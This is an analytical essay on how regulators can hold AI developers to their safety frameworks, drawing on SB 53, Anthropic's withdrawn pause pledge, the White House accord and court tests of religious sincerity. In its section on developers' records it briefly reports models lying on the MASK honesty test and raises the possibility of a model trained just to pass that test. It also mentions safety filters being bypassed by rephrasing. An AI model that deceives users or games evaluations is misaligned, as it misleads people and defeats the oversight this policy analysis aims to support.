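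A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. An earlier version of the bill before the California State Assembly set the maximum at $10 million, but amendments reduced it. A court might find several violations in one episode, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as one.

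An earlier Assembly draft would also have made violations easier to discover. It would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Without those audits, the attorney general depends on published summaries, incident reports and employees who come forward. The final law protects such employees from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

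### Liability for false safety statements

SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It does not apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable ...".

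To qualify for that exception, the developer's statement must be both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a chief executive announces that staff ran every biological test in the framework before a release, when they had skipped one. If she relied on a signed test report that turned out to be wrong, the exception probably protects the company. If she assumed that someone had run the tests, she may have been sincere, but it is hard to call her statement reasonable. This test is stricter than the one courts apply to religious beliefs, which must be sincere but need not be reasonable.

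Promises are harder to fit into a ban on false statements. If a company says "We will hold back any model that crosses the threshold," the statement is false only if the company didn't mean it at the time, and to prove that, the attorney general would need evidence of what executives privately intended. The most useful feature of the law for a regulator is the company's separate duty to comply with its framework. If the promise is in the framework, the attorney general can prove a violation by showing that the company released a model that crossed the threshold, whether or not the company meant the promise when it made it.

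The same statute offers a small form of relief based on this principle. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules. The developer counts as complying with the state's reporting duty only to the extent that it meets those rules, and if it falls short, it violates the California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules are no longer equivalent.

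This arrangement removes much of the duplication that Lehane complained about in OpenAI's letter, at least for incident reports. It also deals with companies that sign up and then fall short, which his letter did not mention.

### Does a binding framework reward vague wording?

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a strong reason to put less in it. A developer that promises to shut a system down within 24 hours can be fined for missing the deadline, so it is safer to write only that it "may" shut the system down. On this view, SB 53 punishes the companies that made the most definite commitments rather than the evasive ones.

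Some evidence suggests that the threat of fines leads developers to loosen the wording of their safety commitments, but it isn't conclusive. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in August and September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the threat of a fine under that law can't be the whole explanation. They may have anticipated the law, been thinking of the EU code, or wanted more freedom.

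Anthropic's response to the law fits the objection better. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a "voluntary safety policy" that might go beyond the law or differ from it. Stelling and colleagues scored the RSP because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance document. Separating the two may be sensible, since a company that wants to try ambitious practices will not want a fine each time one fails. But a regulator should check which document a company is offering when it asks for credit.

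The ban on false statements may also make companies say less in public. A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would find it safest not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. That could well happen in interviews and blog posts, where they don't have to discuss it. It is less likely in the required documents, because a large developer has to cover all ten subjects in its framework and summarise its risk assessments at each release.

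Legislators can require more detail. New York's new RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does, according to Kodama and Chen. The EU code also limits how much signatories can leave out, since it covers matters such as outside evaluation and the access evaluators should have.

Under SB 53 alone, a company gains nothing by being definite and risks a fine. A regulator can change this simply by granting relief only for commitments that pass the five questions. The company then has to weigh the risk of a fine against a benefit. It can still write "may" throughout its framework, but it won't get an exemption. The benefit has to be worth having, and some companies will still prefer to stay vague and do without.

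Companies might then make exact commitments about trivial matters, such as how often a committee meets, and stay vague about releases. The regulator should therefore assess the commitment to withhold a dangerous model first, and give no credit for the others until that one is definite.

Some vagueness is worth keeping, because a fixed threshold can turn out to be wrong, and a company that follows it rigidly may spend months on a minor danger while it neglects a worse one. But the company can still be definite about how it will use its discretion. It could promise, for example, that only the chief executive may override the threshold, and that she will send the regulator her reasons within two days. The regulator could check whether she had done so.

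### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic's RSP shows why it matters who can change a commitment. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly softer. Its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

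The pledge did well on some of the five questions. It had a trigger and an action, and later versions gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. But by 2025 Anthropic had also written in an exception. If a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would then also press the US government to act. Ayobami called this provision worrisome in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

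On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect the same day. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger: the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It describes the new approach as more flexible. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with a procedure for external review. Outsiders may now learn more about Anthropic's models from the reports, but they can no longer hold the company to a promise to stop training.

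Anthropic gave competition and the lack of federal regulation as its reasons for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* quotes a company statement that government policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic made the change a day after the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it a deadline to relax its safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract, but a source told CNN that the two were unrelated.

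*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defends the revision. The author argues that the company had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far, since commitments backed by law are different, but the anger is easy to understand if people had relied on the pledge when they decided to work for the company or trust it.

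Both sides can be right about the pledge. If the policy always allowed revision, Anthropic did not breach it by revising it. This is a reasonable defence for the company, but it is a problem for a regulator, because Anthropic never had to keep the promise once it had changed its mind. A regulator who had granted relief because of the promise would have had no warning. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, published extensive reasons for the change. Doing so is to its credit and helps outsiders judge the decision, but does not restore the commitment.

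SB 53 would probably not have protected Anthropic's pledge to pause. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop developers' transparency practices from being "abandoned quietly". But the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, outside the framework it had designated under the law. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

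On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is some evidence that the company cares about the danger, but a regulator could not have counted on it in advance and cannot make it last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether, when a model looks wrong, developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic was willing to hold models back in November, but it had already dropped the pledge that would have required it to.

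### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is only a page long. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
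- An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The promises to have an outside auditor and a board committee are definite, because a company either has them or does not. But the accord does not define the "robust" controls it requires, and it sets no auditor qualifications, standard of independence or testing method. It also does not require companies to publish the audits or specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give the report to its board and release the model, and it would arguably have done everything it promised.

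The accord has no legal force and no agency supervises it, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government has found a way to enforce it. Because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish any that break them.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, including claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

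The case is much weaker when the promise is vague. The FTC would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", and the company could reply that the word has no fixed meaning. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and many chatbot users have probably never heard of the accord. Even if it won, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. A company could also announce that it was leaving the accord, after which its old promise would no longer mislead anyone.

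Cato worries instead that the government might enforce the accord too freely. The accord sets no limits on what officials may do to a company that falls short, and Cato fears that the executive could impose sanctions with little justification. Both problems come from the accord's vagueness. When nobody can tell whether a company has broken its promise, officials can overlook violations by companies they favor and punish companies they dislike even if those companies kept their promises. A careful developer should therefore want definite commitments too.

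SB 53 may give the accord more force than the FTC can. A signatory's public statement that its auditor found the controls to be working is probably a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it was materially false. A regulator asked to give credit for the accord could also ask the company to write the auditor's access, the committee's powers and a deadline for fixing problems into its published framework. California law would then require the company to do what it had promised at the White House, at least until it changed the framework.

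## Testing sincerity: what courts do with religious claims

A developer can write a definite promise without intending to keep it. American judges have long faced a similar problem, because the law exempts people from some duties because of religious beliefs that nobody else can observe. A man who says that God forbids him to fight may be telling the truth, or he may just want to avoid military service. Judges have developed ways to tell the difference, and some of these methods would help a regulator decide whether a developer means what it says.

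### Why courts leave the truth of a belief alone

The Ballard family led a religious movement called "I AM". They claimed to have shaken hands with Jesus and to have cured hundreds of sick people by spiritual power, and they sold phonograph records that they said would help buyers achieve salvation. Federal prosecutors charged them with using the mail to defraud, and a jury convicted them. The trial judge had told the jurors to ignore whether the claims were true and decide only whether the defendants "honestly and in good faith" believed them.

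An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should also have considered whether the claims were false. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Ballard* (1944). Justice William O. Douglas wrote for a majority of five that people "may believe what they cannot prove". He reasoned that if one jury could find the Ballards' visions false, another could find the miracles of the New Testament false, and members of an unpopular faith could go to prison because their neighbours found it ridiculous.

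The majority settled less than people often assume. It kept the truth of the beliefs away from the jury, but it sent the Ballards' other objections back to the appeals court, and they had argued all along that a jury should not judge their good faith either. (The Supreme Court threw out the indictment two years later for an unrelated reason, the exclusion of women from the jury panels.)

The four dissenters disagreed about the outcome. Chief Justice Harlan Stone and two colleagues would have restored the conviction, since a person can lie about his state of mind just as he can about his health. Justice Robert Jackson saw "nothing but humbug" in the Ballards' teachings, but he would have dismissed the case because he could not see how a court could separate "what is believed from considerations as to what is believable". The best proof that someone lied about an event is that the event never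 happened. A court that does not consider whether a claim is true therefore gives up its most reliable evidence about sincerity, and jurors who find a belief absurd are likely to conclude that the defendant can't really hold it.

Jackson's objection is hard to answer when the claim is about a private vision, but weaker when the belief ought to affect how someone lives. A jury could learn something about whether the Ballards believed in their records by asking whether they played them at home, without deciding whether the records worked. Courts have since relied mostly on this kind of evidence.

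### Draft objectors

Courts first began regularly testing the sincerity of religious claims in draft cases. After the Second World War, federal law excused any man who opposed "participation in war in any form" because of his religious training and belief. Men who were not excused might be sent to fight in Korea or Vietnam, so many had a reason to pretend they held such beliefs.

Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, asked his draft board for two exemptions in January 1951, one as a conscientious objector and one as a farmer. He said he would bring more of his father's land under cultivation and "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort". The board refused both requests in February. Eight days later he asked to be classified as a minister, although he had written on his original form that this exemption did not apply to him, and within a week he had left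 the factory. He later told a government hearing officer that he could not accept even noncombatant service, because a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them.

In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld Witmer's conviction for refusing to join the army. Justice Clark found nothing in Witmer's manner to suggest he was insincere, so he looked at what Witmer had said and when. Witmer said he would not help a war even indirectly, but he had offered to grow food for the war effort. He claimed to be a minister only after his claim for exemption as a farmer failed, and he produced no evidence that he had ever expressed his objection to war before. Clark thought the failed farmer and minister claims were a reason to doubt that objection.

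Officials disagreed about Witmer. The FBI's report included statements that he appeared "very religious and very sincere", and the hearing officer who interviewed him recommended the exemption. Staff at the Department of Justice then read the file and recommended against it. The Supreme Court reviewed only whether the draft authorities' decision had some "basis in fact", so it did not decide who was right. Witmer may well have been sincere. A sincere man might claim every exemption that could apply to him, and the Witnesses teach that all of them are ministers. The case is therefore good evidence of what officials may treat as signs of insincerity, but it gives little reason to think those signs are reliable.

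Ten years later, in *United States v. Seeger*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exemption to men without a conventional belief in God, if their beliefs held the same place in their lives as belief in God does for others. The Court repeated that officials could not question whether a belief was true, but said they had to resolve the "threshold question of sincerity", whether the man truly held it, in every case.

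Nobody doubted Daniel Seeger's sincerity. He came from a devout Catholic home, had studied Quaker teaching closely, and volunteered for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation. Years of reading and volunteering are much harder to fake than an answer on a form. But many sincere people have no such history, so a test that relies on one will tend to favour the educated and the well organised.

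### A marijuana church, a craft shop and a nasal swab

Courts examine a belief more closely when the believer could make money from it. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) of 1993 lets people challenge federal rules that substantially burden their religious practice. Danuel and Mary Quaintance relied on it after border agents arrested them in New Mexico with about 172 pounds of marijuana in an accomplice's car. They belonged to the Church of Cognizance, which Danuel had founded in 1991 and which teaches that marijuana is a deity and a sacrament.

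Judge Gorsuch (2010), in *United States v. Quaintance*, agreed with the trial judge that the Quaintances did not sincerely hold the religious beliefs they claimed about marijuana. Their accomplice, Timothy Kripner, testified that they spoke of being in the marijuana "business" and complained that some "bad weed" he sold them would hurt it. They needed $100,000 to get Mary Quaintance's brother out of jail, and promised Kripner $35,000 to make deliveries that would raise the money. The night before the first trip, they took him into the church and gave him a certificate as an authorised courier, but they never asked whether he shared their beliefs. He also sold them cocaine, which made it harder to believe that they used marijuana only as worship.

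The court could weigh all this without deciding whether marijuana is a god. But it did have to trust Kripner, a drug dealer who faced up to forty years in prison when he testified for the government. The trial judge had watched him testify and believed him, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's finding that a witness is credible.

Four years later the Supreme Court held that RFRA protects closely held companies, meaning those with a small number of owners. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, had objected to paying for certain contraceptives through the company's employee health insurance, and the Court ruled in the family's favour. Nobody had disputed the owners' sincerity, but Justice Samuel Alito warned, citing *Quaintance*, that a company's claim would fail if it used religion as a pretext to save money.

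Adams and Barmore, in *Questioning Sincerity*, set out the evidence a court could have used if anyone had challenged the family's sincerity. Hobby Lobby closed on Sundays, which cost it millions in sales every year, and it refused to sell alcohol. The exemption was unlikely to save it money, because the government had calculated that contraceptive coverage would pay for itself. But the company had paid for some of the contraceptives it objected to before it sued. Its owners said they hadn't known the drugs were in their insurance plan.

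Employers have had to judge many more religious claims since staff began asking to be excused from Covid vaccination during the pandemic. Go Syfert's *United States v. Ballard*, an entry in a legal citation index, lists *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* among the recent cases that quote the 1944 ruling. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided *Detwiler* in September 2025. An Oregon hospital had excused Sherry Detwiler from vaccination on religious grounds but required her to take regular nasal-swab tests. She objected to the tests too, because she believed that the swabs carried a carcinogen and that her faith required her to protect her body from harmful substances. The court ruled against her without calling her faith insincere. It treated her view of the swabs as a medical judgment, which the law on religious accommodation does not protect.

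### What judges look for

Adams and Barmore regard a motive to lie as the most important factor in judging sincerity. Courts can't decide a case on motive alone, because every draft objector, sincere or not, gained something by staying out of the army. Some exemptions are so unpleasant that few people would lie to get them. For example, one state prison system's kosher diet consisted of a fruit, a vegetable, a granola bar and a liquid supplement at every meal.

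Judges are suspicious of a belief that appears just when it becomes useful. In one draft case, officials held it against a man that he did not claim to be a conscientious objector until two years after he registered. But people sometimes discover what they believe only when they have to act on it. In *Ramirez v. Collier* (2022), a condemned prisoner in Texas asked to have his pastor touch him and pray aloud during his execution. Most of the Supreme Court readily accepted that he was sincere. Justice Clarence Thomas concluded from the same history of requests that he kept changing his demands to stay alive.

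Behaviour that contradicts the belief also counts against a claimant. A court in Washington, D.C., refused to excuse a Jewish man from appearing on the Sabbath because he worked on Saturdays. But religious people often fall short of their own rules, and Brady's *Religious Sincerity and Imperfection* argues for a test that would protect prisoners who lapse but still believe. Some prisons allow an inmate a fixed number of lapses before withdrawing a special diet. This seems sensible, since officials can act on a pattern without treating a single lapse as proof of fraud.

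The most persuasive evidence of sincerity is probably hardship the claimant has already endured. One New York prisoner spent more than three and a half years in medical confinement for following what he said his religion required, and the court saw little reason to doubt him. Economists would call this a costly signal, which is informative because someone who was only pretending would probably have given up much sooner.

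### Do courts catch only careless liars?

Adams and Barmore are confident that courts can test whether a religious claim is sincere. If someone claims a religious objection to broccoli but knowingly eats it every week, a judge can find him insincere without deciding whether eating broccoli is wrong. They point to courts' decades of experience with draftees, drug defendants, prisoners, and debtors who gave their money to a church shortly before bankruptcy. In a marijuana case, a federal appeals court said that nobody has to accept a defendant's "mere say-so".

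Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Hobby Lobby*, wanted to keep courts out of evaluating sincerity altogether. Law and Religion Forum's *Ballard and Sincere Religious Beliefs* (2015) raises the question of whether courts should analyse sincerity, as well as how. Brady complains that judges in prison cases have never developed a formal test, and suggests adapting the one from *Witmer*. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law describes sincerity in such cases as "rarely at issue" and generally presumed.

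The cases that Adams and Barmore cite are also consistent with courts catching only careless liars. The Quaintances discussed their business with a man who later testified against them. A more careful trafficker would have held regular services, recruited his couriers months in advance and never mentioned customers. Nobody knows how many such people have won exemptions, or what share of liars courts catch, because courts record a successful fraud as a sincere belief.

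For claimants with good lawyers, the sceptics are probably right. The factors are public, and a company that expects to ask for an exemption can spend a year building the right record. The factors are still useful, because a pretender may have to behave like a believer for years, and many will decide that the exemption isn't worth the trouble. A regulator should treat a good record as a reason to take a claim seriously, but should be much more confident about a finding of insincerity than about a finding of sincerity.

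Adams and Barmore suggest that Congress could write some of the factors into law. Bankruptcy law already does this. It generally protects a donation to a church from creditors if it is less than 15% of the donor's income, or if it fits the donor's past giving. A court can apply that rule by looking at bank statements. Congress could similarly tell courts to presume that a company is sincere if it took the same position before the dispute began, or if it gained nothing financially from the exemption.

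### Making the answer matter less

Lawmakers have found two ways to grant exemptions without having to judge each claimant's sincerity correctly. One is to require a substitute duty. In the Second World War, about 12,000 objectors who refused any military role did civilian work in places such as forestry camps and mental hospitals, usually without wages. From 1951, Congress required men who objected even to noncombatant service to do civilian work, normally for two years.

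A substitute duty reduces what someone can gain by lying. A man who wanted to avoid two years of military service to get on with his career would gain nothing by pretending to be an objector, because he would spend those two years working in a hospital. Alternative service was less of a deterrent to a man who only wanted to avoid being shot, since he would be safe in the hospital, but the country still got two years of useful work from him. Because false claims did less damage, officials could tolerate more mistakes in judging sincerity.

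If an alternative duty is to test sincerity, it must impose a burden similar to the original's. During the Civil War, a man could escape the draft by paying a substantial fee or sending someone else in his place. The expense separated rich men from poor ones but did not show who sincerely objected to fighting. Similarly, a regulator would learn little about a very large company's convictions by letting it buy its way out of a duty, for example by funding a research institute.

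If a developer says that its own testing is thorough enough to excuse it from a state's tests, the regulator could grant the exemption on condition that the developer gives an outside evaluator equivalent access to its models. The regulator would then get an evaluation whatever the developer's motive, and seeking an exemption would not help a developer avoid scrutiny. A developer that wanted to avoid duplicate testing would have little reason to refuse the condition.

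The other method is to make sure that nobody suffers if the claim is false. Under the Affordable Care Act, most employers' health plans had to cover contraception. Religious charities, hospitals and colleges that objected could say so by signing a short form, which lawyers call self-certification. The government did not investigate whether they meant it. The employer's insurer or plan administrator then had to arrange the coverage separately, at no cost to the employer or its staff. An employer therefore gained very little by lying, and its employees had coverage either way.

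In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court relied on this arrangement to show that the government had a gentler option than forcing the owners to pay. Alito wrote that the effect on the company's female employees would be "precisely zero" if the government extended the arrangement to them. Some religious employers still refused to sign the form because they thought signing it made them complicit. In 2018 the government allowed objecting employers to opt out completely, with no substitute coverage, and in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so. The government estimated that at least 70,000 women stood to lose free contraception. It was reasonable to take employers at their word while the substitute coverage was automatic, but once it became optional, employees could lose coverage because of an employer's declaration, whether or not it was sincere.

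A regulator can apply the same test to a developer's self-declaration and accept it where a false one would do other people very little harm, as with a report that another authority already holds.

### How well the comparison fits AI developers

The comparison with religious claims is only an analogy, and it is most useful for detecting pretext. A regulator can ask, as judges do, when the developer made its commitment and what benefits were available at the time. A company that published its thresholds two years before anyone proposed an exemption has a history rather like Seeger's, while one that adopts a framework in the week it applies for relief looks more like Kripner on the night he joined the church.

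OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom falls in between. The company had only recently announced that it would sign the EU code, but it had good reasons to sign because of its position in Europe, and it had already agreed to federal evaluations. The timing is therefore weak evidence of whether the company was sincere.

The regulator can also compare what a developer tells different audiences, as the draft authorities did with Witmer. Suppose a company tells officials its models are so dangerous that only federal specialists should test them, and tells hospitals that the same models are safe enough for every ward. Both statements might be true if they refer to different uses. But the company should be able to explain this, and a poor explanation would be some evidence of insincerity.

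The costs a company bears are good evidence of a commitment only if they result from that particular commitment. Hobby Lobby's Sunday closing showed that its owners were serious Christians, but it was weaker evidence of what they thought about particular contraceptives. Similarly, spending $50 million on safety research shows that a developer cares about safety research, but the best evidence that it would hold back a finished model is that it has done so before and lost business as a result.

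Financial motive is harder to use, because almost every developer that asks for relief would save money by getting it, though the amount varies. Permission to skip a duplicate report might save a few salaries, whereas immunity from lawsuits could be worth billions and would make years of careful pretence worthwhile. Evidence of sincerity is therefore least reliable when the developer is asking for the most valuable relief.

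#### Whose sincerity?

In the religious cases, a court can hear testimony from the believer. This was possible even with Hobby Lobby, because a single family owned the company and agreed about religion. Adams and Barmore acknowledge that courts would face new problems with publicly traded companies, which may have millions of owners and whose managers have duties to shareholders.

A frontier developer is closer to the publicly traded company, even if its shares aren't listed. Its head of safety may sincerely believe in the framework, while its finance director regards it as marketing and its largest investor has never read it. It isn't clear whose belief a regulator should examine. The most useful is probably that of whoever can approve a release, but that person may leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, and most of the directors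 who had dismissed him then left the board.

The Supreme Court also accepted in 1971 that a man could qualify as a conscientious objector to the draft even if he admitted that his convictions might change. This was fair to him, and the risk was small because each decision covered one man's service for a couple of years. A regulator who grants relief to an AI developer needs the commitment to last through new management, new investors and much more capable models. Anthropic's executives may have been sincere both when they pledged in 2023 to pause if safeguards fell behind and when they dropped the pledge in 2026.

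#### Why a regulator can ask about the truth

The First Amendment protects religious freedom, so American judges avoid asking whether a religious belief is true. A safety plan has no comparable protection. Developers have free speech rights and may be able to challenge some laws that force them to make statements, but the Constitution does not entitle them to an exemption merely for believing their models are safe.

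This removes Jackson's difficulty. He complained that courts had to judge the Ballards' honesty without the most convincing evidence, which was whether their stories were true. An AI regulator can look at that evidence. If a developer says that its model fell below the biological threshold, and its own test logs show that the model scored well above it, the regulator knows that the statement was false and has strong evidence that someone knew. A regulator who examined only sincerity would be accepting a restriction designed to protect worshippers from the state, even though no worshippers are involved.

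*Detwiler* is a closer model for AI than *Ballard*. The hospital did not have to accept its employee's opinion about a chemical just because she held it for religious reasons. A regulator can likewise respect that a developer's founders believe they have a duty to protect humanity, and still check whether the company's filter blocks questions about pathogens.

#### Who bears the risk?

Religious exemptions become harder to justify when they burden other people. In *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that gave employees an absolute right not to work on their Sabbath. Donald Thornton, a department manager at a chain store, had refused to work on Sundays. The Court did not need to question his faith to object that the law ignored everyone else, including an employer who might be short of staff and colleagues who would have to give up their own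 weekends.

The people an AI exemption endangers have even less connection to the developer than Thornton's colleagues had to him. If a developer skips a test and its model later helps someone release a pathogen, the victims may never have used the model or heard of the developer. They can't bargain over the exemption, and most of them will not live in the state that granted it. Their interests should weigh at least as heavily as the interest Thornton's colleagues had in taking weekends off.

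Under RFRA, too, sincerity is not enough. A claimant who proves a sincere religious belief and a substantial burden on it still loses if the government shows that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to pursue it. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for a small religious group that used a banned drug in its ceremonies, because the government had failed to show a compelling interest in stopping that group. The government could much more easily prove a compelling interest in preventing a biological attack. It would be strange for regulators to give more weight to a developer's sincerity about its safety plan than courts give to a claimant's sincerity about religion.

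#### Sincere and wrong

Even if a regulator knew a developer's intentions perfectly, it would still have to answer the main question of whether the model is safe enough. In *Sicurella v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Witmer*, the government admitted that the objector was sincere. The justices still had to decide whether his beliefs amounted to the opposition to war that Congress had required. He won because his beliefs met that legal standard, and a safety framework has to meet a standard too.

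A sincere developer can fail that standard through ordinary mistakes. Its staff may test a model for a month and miss an ability that a user discovers in a weekend. They may trust a filter because it stopped every attack they thought of, and then someone gets past it by rephrasing a question. The developer's honesty doesn't make the public safer in either case. Good intentions might even make such mistakes more likely, if people who are sure of their motives see less need for outside checks.

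Sincerity can also push a company towards a release. Suppose a developer's leaders honestly believe the world is better off if a careful company builds the most capable models before a careless one does. If their new model crosses a threshold when a rival is a month behind, that belief gives them a reason to release it anyway, and they might do so with a clearer conscience than executives who only wanted revenue.

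A regulator deciding whether to grant an exemption should therefore follow SB 53's rule for mistaken safety statements, which requires them to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. If an outside evaluator gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, the developer should lose its exemption for that model, even if its staff sincerely believed the safeguards would hold.

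## What a developer's record shows

Past conduct is the best evidence a regulator has of how a developer will treat an inconvenient promise, provided that the developer's earlier promises were also inconvenient to keep. A regulator learns almost nothing when a company keeps a promise to publish its new model's test results, because good results attract customers and most companies would have published them anyway. The regulator learns a good deal when a company finishes a model, finds that it crosses a safety threshold, and delays the sale for three months while a competitor takes its customers.

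Broken promises are most revealing when they would have been easy to keep. Many companies might break a promise that threatens their main product, but a company that fails to finish a promised document on time has broken its word under almost no pressure.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point for each question if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

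The companies were most reliable in keeping promises that also helped their sales. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market incentives. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, and only they had agreed to give a government body direct access to their models.

The companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But half of them received credit automatically because they didn't make audio or image models. A regulator should leave promises that never applied to a company out of its total, since the company couldn't have broken them.

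Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among eleven companies with no points, while a chart shows it with full marks. On either figure, most companies had published nothing to show that they were protecting the weights as they had promised.

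The companies may still have protected their model weights, because Wang and colleagues scored only public disclosure and deliberately ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company with excellent security could score zero because it did not want to help thieves by describing it, and another could earn a point by describing a rule that its staff routinely ignored. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that said nothing about the other seven had not necessarily broken them. The wording of the commitments was also open to interpretation. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only about three-quarters of the answers before discussing the rest with their colleagues.

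OpenAI's 83% therefore shows that the company explained itself to the public better than its competitors did. This is somewhat useful to regulators, because a company that writes things down is easier to check, but the score does not measure safety.

### xAI's late framework

The companies that signed the Seoul agreement in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft made up mostly of placeholders in February 2025, and a fuller version in August. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher counts the August version as six months late. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their own rules, so a regulator should read her account as an argument against the developers.

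xAI's delay is a bad sign mainly because it was so easy to avoid. Writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model. In xAI's defence, it did publish something in February, and several other companies that joined the agreement still had no framework at the end of the year.

The August version set an unusually definite rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do.

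xAI's argument might have been a good reason to write an exception into the framework. As Gallagher describes the rule, though, it had no exception for coding models, and xAI offered one only when it had a model that needed it. A regulator should count this as a broken commitment, and a fairly serious one, because the company had chosen the limit itself only a week before.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the model would be under the limit only if it lied 49% of the time.) The improvement may be real. It is also what one would expect if a company had trained a model until it just passed one particular test, and an outside evaluator could find out by testing the model's honesty in some other way.

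### Google's Deep Think release

Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models might break its commitments on testing and transparency. A release in February 2026 led to a more specific dispute.

On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to run safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this one surely did. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further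 evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start.

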